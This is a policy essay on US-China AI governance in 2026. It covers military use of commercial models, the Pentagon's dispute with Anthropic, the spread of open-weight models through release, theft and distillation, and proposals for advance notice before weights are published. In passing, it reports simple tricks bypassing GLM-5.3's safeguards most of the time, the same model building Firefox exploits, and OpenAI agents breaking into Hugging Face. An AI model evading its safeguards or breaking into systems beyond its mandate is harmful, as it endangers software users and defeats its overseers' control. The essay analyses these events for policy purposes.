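| It supplies a version for the Pentagon alone | The AI Act stops; SB 53 leaves out lawful federal activity | The declaration's measures on testing and training begin |
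| A contractor builds that version into a targeting system | The same gaps | The declaration, the UN resolution and the law of war |
| An officer acts on what the system recommends | None | The law of war; the Shenzhen understanding, at least if the action is "major" |
| A civilian spy agency uses it to break into a foreign network | None | Largely none, since the texts concern armed forces |

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used purely for military or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a company. A firm that sells the same system to an army and to hospitals must still comply with the act, but the European Commission can't use the act to ask what the army does with the system.

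Other civilian texts have similar exclusions. The General Assembly's first resolution on safe AI, led by the United States in March 2024, and a Chinese-led resolution that July cover only the "non-military domain". The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI excludes national defence. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

Neither set of rules covers the handover of a commercial model to a state's armed forces. No text in either column obliges a state to tell a rival that its forces have adopted such a model, which version they received or which safeguards the supplier removed. Each set still makes sense for its own purpose, and a parliament has good reasons to keep a product regulator out of military planning.

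Some measures in the military agreements are also hard to apply to a purchased model. Testing and deactivation pose little difficulty, because the Pentagon tests each version of Claude and an army can switch off software that it runs itself. But it is hard to specify the declaration's "explicit, well-defined uses" for a model that people buy because it can do almost anything. An army could record that a model is for summarising maintenance reports, and an officer could then ask it to rank targets. The audit measure is harder still to apply, since developers normally keep their training data and methods secret. In the California case, the Pentagon called Claude a "black box" in a memorandum, and the government conceded that other AI models are black boxes too.

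Weapons reviews have a similar gap. The 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check that a new weapon is lawful, and the United States, which has not joined, does this as a matter of policy. These reviews would cover a missile with a model inside it, but they might not cover a model that staff officers consult through a web page, because it isn't obviously a weapon even if its answers determine where the missile goes.

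It is also unclear how much weight the US government still gives the declaration. In a January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" about responsible AI with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

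The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had asked in autumn 2025 for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to declare it a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security, or to use the Defense Production Act, which would treat it as essential, to make it provide Claude without the limits.

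Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon then formally excluded Anthropic under two laws, so two courts heard the case.

The California court ruled on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. It held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, in a law Congress passed to address sabotage by adversaries. By then the government had backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after the Pentagon had installed it.

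On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority relied on limits that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation that was already under way. The California court had read that episode differently, noting that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection.

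Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. Unless the court does so, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems.

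### What Beijing could learn from the terms

Anthropic's terms, now public, would give little reassurance to an analyst in Beijing trying to find out whether the American armed forces might use Claude against China. The terms allowed offensive hacking, which is one of the things China fears most, and their surveillance ban protected only Americans. The ban on autonomous killing applied only to Anthropic's product, and Hegseth had told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

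The analyst also couldn't tell whether the Pentagon had kept to the terms, because even Anthropic can't tell. The California court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit" that the company has no technical means of enforcing.

Limits trained into a model are different because they go wherever the weights go. That difference is probably the best way to reconcile the two rulings, since the California judge was describing the contract and the appeals court was mostly describing the training. An outsider could in principle test for trained limits, but in practice the analyst could at best test the public Claude, which may refuse requests that Claude Gov accepts. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version.

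The dispute does show that Anthropic meant what it wrote. It kept the two bans even though, by its own evidence, the lost contracts could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. Accepting that possible loss makes its promise more believable, but Anthropic is a company and commands no troops.

The analyst learns that the Pentagon will not let a supplier decide how it fights. This doesn't show that the Pentagon plans to use autonomous weapons, because a ministry might object to any supplier's veto, and Hegseth had called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". A cautious Chinese planner would still prepare for that possibility. The Shenzhen understanding is vague, but it should matter more to that planner than Anthropic's contract did, because the president can give orders to the armed forces.

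The lawsuit was a better transparency measure than the use policy. The Pentagon and Anthropic had opposite interests, so a fact that neither disputed, such as the company's lack of access to installed models, deserves some trust. But lawsuits don't provide information on a regular schedule, and if companies conclude that written limits bring punishment, they will write fewer of them.

### Does it matter where the model came from?

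A good reply to the worry about gaps is that the law of war and rules of conduct bind armed forces whatever tools they use. The rule against bombing hospitals still applies to a commander who acts on a chatbot's advice. If the Shenzhen understanding requires a human in a decision, it does so whether the software came from a weapons laboratory or a commercial vendor. On this view, the handover needs no special rules.

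The reply is right about responsibility. China would have cared little whether the chatbot that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship was a commercial or a government product, because American sailors would have done the boarding. This is a strong reason for future agreements to cover acts and decisions instead of types of AI.

It is less convincing about reassurance, because a rival can see where a ship sails but not whether an officer read a recommendation before approving it. Shoker and colleagues suggest publishing a model's known weaknesses in advance, so that if a government later blames an accident on its software, the other side is more likely to believe it. When an army buys a model, the supplier may know many of those weaknesses, but not how the army has set the model up.

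Military conduct rules also don't cover harm that no military causes. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no armed force was using them, so none of the texts in the first table applied. Under international law, a state is generally responsible for a private company's acts only if it directed or controlled them, though it may also have a duty to stop harm it knows about. The incident channel is better suited to such accidents.

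Washington and Beijing could narrow the gap a little by putting the Shenzhen understanding in writing and stating that it covers any AI their armed forces or intelligence agencies use, including commercial models. Each could also describe how it accepts such a model, including who tests it, who may change it afterwards and who can turn it off. Neither would have to name the model or its uses. The United States would reveal very little new, since the California court has already published most of this information for Claude.

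## What can states promise once models can be copied or downloaded?

The American government can promise that an officer will stay involved whenever its forces use Claude, because it commands the officer, but it can't promise anything about how a criminal gang in another country will use a model it downloaded for free. Washington and Beijing may not know the gang exists until it attacks someone.

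### Three ways out

The simplest way for a capability to leave its builder is an open release, in which the developer publishes the weights. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, did this with GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026. The model has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 8 bits each, they take up 320 gigabytes and fit in the memory of one server with eight H100 chips. Renting that server at $2 per chip per hour would cost $16 an hour.

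A thief who gets into a developer's network can take the same kind of file. Copying 320 gigabytes takes about 43 minutes at a gigabit per second. If the company limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to a megabit per second, copying the file would take about 30 days, which would give security staff much longer to notice.

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. To distil a rival's model, a developer opens accounts with the rival's service, sends it many chosen tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer never sees the rival's weights, and it still needs chips and a decent model to start from. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so disputes are about permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million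 exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily match. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the Chinese companies' models gained.

| Route | What gets out | Can a government see it? | Can it stop it? | Can it reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | The whole model | Yes, on the day | Only if it has power over the developer | No |
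| Theft | The whole model | Often not, since the company may miss it | Partly, through better security | No, once the thief has spare copies |
| Distillation | Some abilities, in a different model | Only if the company spots the accounts | Partly, by closing accounts | No |

### How far behind the free models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.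 The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag in hacking ability looked longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, compares models on an index of cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, scored 160 on this index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

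Part of the difference between three months and six or seven is due to timing. Epoch AI published its comparison in mid-October, seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were released and before Kimi K3.1 Pro's were. GLM-5.3 was about five months behind when it was released.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, the model did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so it concluded that the lag had narrowed. There is less sign of narrowing in general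 ability. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 measurement, listed in *Open-weight models*.

Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The time between when a company discovers an ability and when that ability becomes freely available is therefore longer than these lags, and a warning sent at discovery would give defenders some of that extra time.

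### From discovery to download

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to look for flaws in important software and, by Anthropic's count, found more than 10,000. GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after the announcement. GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview. But *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a 2026 study by Anthropic staff (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues), found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks by itself. In the study's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that finding, though The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar one from the nonprofit SaferAI, in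 whose tests the earlier GLM-5.2 refused no offensive hacking tasks.

To see how much a warning helps at each stage, suppose warned defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 60 days. If they start t days before the weights become public, the share still unfixed on that day is 0.5^(t/60).

| When defenders get the warning | Who can use the ability then | Days left | Weak systems still unfixed at release |
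|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March: the company finds it in a test (assumed date) | The company's staff | 174 | 13% |
| 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | 143 | 19% |
| 14 August: Z.ai is holding back GLM-5.3's weights | Z.ai's customers and partners as well | 14 | 85% |
| 28 August: Z.ai publishes the weights | Anyone with a suitable server | 0 | 100% |

The 60-day figure is invented, and a power company that can update its equipment only during yearly maintenance would take much longer. But most of the benefit comes from a warning months before release, while only the first developer knows about the ability. Getting the warning a month earlier, at discovery, adds fairly little.

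A warning after release can still speed up repairs, but the repairs can also help attackers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of its security fixes before users receive them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 work out the underlying flaws from those fixes. The model built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Users could have lost files and passwords just by opening a malicious web page. Before August, an attacker would have needed either real skill or a company's permission to do this so cheaply.

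Some doubt that the head start mattered much. In the autumn Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become open-weight in April, because GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month with little visible damage. A wave of serious software flaws that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it and concedes that "fine" may undersell the turbulence ahead.

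The events of the autumn can't really settle his question, because defenders had already spent nearly five months fixing software with Mythos when GLM-5.3 arrived. An open release in April would have given them no time. He is right that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and that defenders can use open models too. Xiao notes that one of Z.ai's open models helped contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

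### What a promise between two governments covers

A promise between states can lose credibility even if both keep it, because criminals can download models and carry out the attacks the states promised not to make. Suppose Washington and Beijing promise not to use AI agents against each other's hospitals, and both keep their word. Criminals could still attack a hospital in Shanghai, and to the people there it would look as if Washington had broken its promise. To use invented numbers, if criminals make 20 such attacks a year and investigators have a 5% chance of wrongly blaming an American agency for each one, there is a 64% chance of at least one false accusation in a year. With 100 attacks a year, there would be an average of five.

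In April, only a few suspects could have carried out an attack that needed Mythos's abilities. By September, anyone who could rent the right server could have done it. Recognising the model doesn't identify the country either, because American and Chinese agencies can run each other's open-weight models. Investigators can still look at who rented the servers and where the stolen data went, but a careful attacker can disguise both.

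The United States and China have roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to a UN scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). An agreement between the two countries can therefore cover the training of frontier models fairly well. It covers the use of downloaded models much less well, since nearly any country has a few servers that can run them.

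Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for what its own agencies do, and for what private people do if it instructs, directs or controls them. Supplying the means usually isn't enough. The United States armed, trained and paid the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, and the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that this support was illegal. But the court didn't hold the United States responsible for the rebels' own crimes, because nobody had proved that it controlled those operations. A Chinese government that lets Z.ai publish a model for the whole world is much further removed from any particular attack than the United States was from the Contras' crimes.

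A state can also become responsible for a private act by adopting it as its own, as Iran did when its leaders endorsed the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. Telling Beijing that an American company caused an accident doesn't adopt the company's act, so American lawyers have little reason to block a factual notice for fear that it would make the United States responsible.

Due diligence is a separate duty. A state may not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state, and it must do what it reasonably can to prevent this. The duty can apply even when nobody knows who did the damage. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

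Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group that included the United States and China recommended it as a voluntary norm. Several European governments regard it as law, but the United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support that view.

Whether it is a norm or a law, the duty depends on what a state knows, and another state can inform it with a message. Suppose AI agents on a rented server in Virginia are attacking a Chinese hospital. Beijing sends Washington the server's address and the times of the attack. Washington can no longer say that it didn't know, and it can ask the hosting company to disconnect the machine. The two governments don't have to agree first on who was behind the agents. Each could promise to act on such a request within, say, 24 hours. This promise would still make sense after models had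 spread, because it covers servers on each government's own soil. Its weakness is that the attacker can move to a server in a third country within minutes.

Applying due diligence to the open release itself would be a stretch. The Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities would have a state notify its neighbours before it allows an activity that could cause serious harm across a border. But they cover only harm with physical causes, such as a chemical leak, and they never became a treaty. A developer that publishes a model also doesn't know of any particular attack someone will carry out with it.

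Governments control their own spies, so they could promise not to steal weights. In September 2015 President Obama and President Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the deal. The agreement left out spying for national security, and a frontier model's weights are both a trade secret and a military asset. A new promise would therefore have to name weights explicitly, and even then the victim might never learn of a theft.

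### Is misuse by criminals and terrorists the easiest place to start?

Many people in the United States and China would reply that the spread of models makes cooperation easier because it gives the two governments a common enemy. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls misuse by non-state groups "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation". She suggests that the governments start with hacking and biological weapons. They could agree on which kinds of infrastructure deserve protection and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable uses of AI.

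The chair's statement at July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai similarly called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks. After the May summit, Bessent proposed keeping powerful models away from non-state groups, and in late August this was reportedly still on his agenda for the talks, according to the Center for American Progress.

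The argument is strong, though limited. A country that helps stop a gang from attacking hospitals gives up no military advantage. It also doesn't have to reveal how good its best model is, since the danger comes from models that everyone already has. Sharing information about a flaw that criminals are exploiting gives away less than disclosing a training run.

The American and Chinese governments mean different things by keeping AI out of the wrong hands. For Washington, it tends to mean restricting who can get a model, which would also restrict Chinese companies that give their models away. For Beijing, the wrong hands can include groups that the United States doesn't regard as dangerous. The United States took the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group, off one of its terrorism lists in 2020, while China still calls it a terrorist organisation. The two governments would therefore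 find it easier to agree on a list of forbidden acts, such as shutting down a hospital's network, than on a list of forbidden users.

A criminal gang may also work part of the time for an intelligence service, and a government will hesitate to share evidence about hackers it occasionally employs. Cooperation on crime would work best where neither government has anything to hide, but suspicion probably does the least harm in those cases.

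### Why neither government restricts open models

After Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. In September, the administration issued a cybersecurity warning about the practice. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. According to Xiao, China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

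This dispute makes reassurance harder. To catch distillation, an American company must identify its customers and look for patterns in their queries, and Chinese commentators have attacked this kind of identification as covert monitoring. A company that shares its evidence also shows rivals how to avoid detection. Washington can call distillation theft and Beijing can call it normal competition, and they have not yet agreed on a test to distinguish the two.

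The Center for American Progress reports that the Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight models but met resistance from American technology companies. The benefits of open models that AISI lists may explain this resistance. A business can run an open model on its own machines, which keeps its data private, and the supplier can't later change or withdraw the model. The Center adds that the government's voluntary framework exempts Chinese open-weight models. Officials can therefore use the framework to get early access to closed American models, which their developers could still withdraw after release, but not to Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. The government can test an open model without permission, but only after its public release.

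China has made openness central to its AI diplomacy. In July Xi Jinping opened the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries have signed up to found, with a speech that put openness first. He also said that AI must stay secure and under human control, which some experts took as a sign that Beijing might restrict open releases if they caused security problems.

Z.ai's own behaviour points slightly in that direction. *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company added two weeks of safety evaluation before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, because of the model's hacking skills. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as its reason for such a delay.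 The licence also requires a security review, but only of organisations that have more than $10 billion in yearly revenue and offer the model to others as a service. This requirement would not cover criminal gangs, which would ignore the licence anyway.

With American companies and Chinese diplomacy both in favour of open models, the two governments are unlikely to agree on banning them soon.

### Notice before an open release

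States could more easily agree to notify each other before a model's weights are made public. Advance notice is more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because nobody can undo the release.

Companies already give some public notice before releasing weights. Z.ai held GLM-5.3's weights back for two weeks. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, 12 days later (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Both periods were shorter than American officials seem to need. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out. Part of that time may have gone into writing and clearance, but 12 days' notice still leaves little time for testing and none for acting on the results.

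A workable rule might be 30 days' notice to the other government before a developer publishes the weights of a model that passes an agreed level on public hacking tests. The notice would give the release date, the test scores and a description of the safeguards. Before the release, the other government's testers could use the model through the developer's service, but that government would have no veto. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two such tests before it released the weights, so this would not be a big step for the company.

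Breaches of a promise to give notice before publishing model weights would be unusually easy to spot. If a company published weights without notice, the breach would be public that day, whereas a secret training run may never be discovered. Anyone could then run the same tests on the published weights to check the declared scores. In this respect, the measure is closer to advance notice of a missile launch than almost anything else states could agree on for AI.

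The notice would have a modest direct benefit for defenders. If they fix half of the remaining weak systems every 60 days, as assumed earlier, 71% would still be unfixed after a 30-day notice, compared with 85% after a 14-day notice. The notice would help governments more, because they could warn hospitals and power companies about particular weaknesses and would be less likely to mistake a wave of new attacks for a rival's campaign.

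Beijing would object that 30 days' notice of a strong Chinese model gives American officials 30 days to threaten sanctions. The rule would need a promise from both sides not to use a notice as grounds for trade measures, and Chinese companies might not believe that promise after the distillation dispute. The United States could help by going first, for example by sending notice before Amazon publishes the weights of Ergo's successor.

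Coverage is harder to fix. CNAS counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight models, and a new company could join them before either government had paid it much attention. Thousands of people may modify a model after its release, and nobody could give notice of every version, so the rule could cover only the original developer. It also wouldn't bind developers in France or South Korea, but Washington and Beijing could fairly easily invite other governments to join, since the notice contains only what the public will learn a month later.
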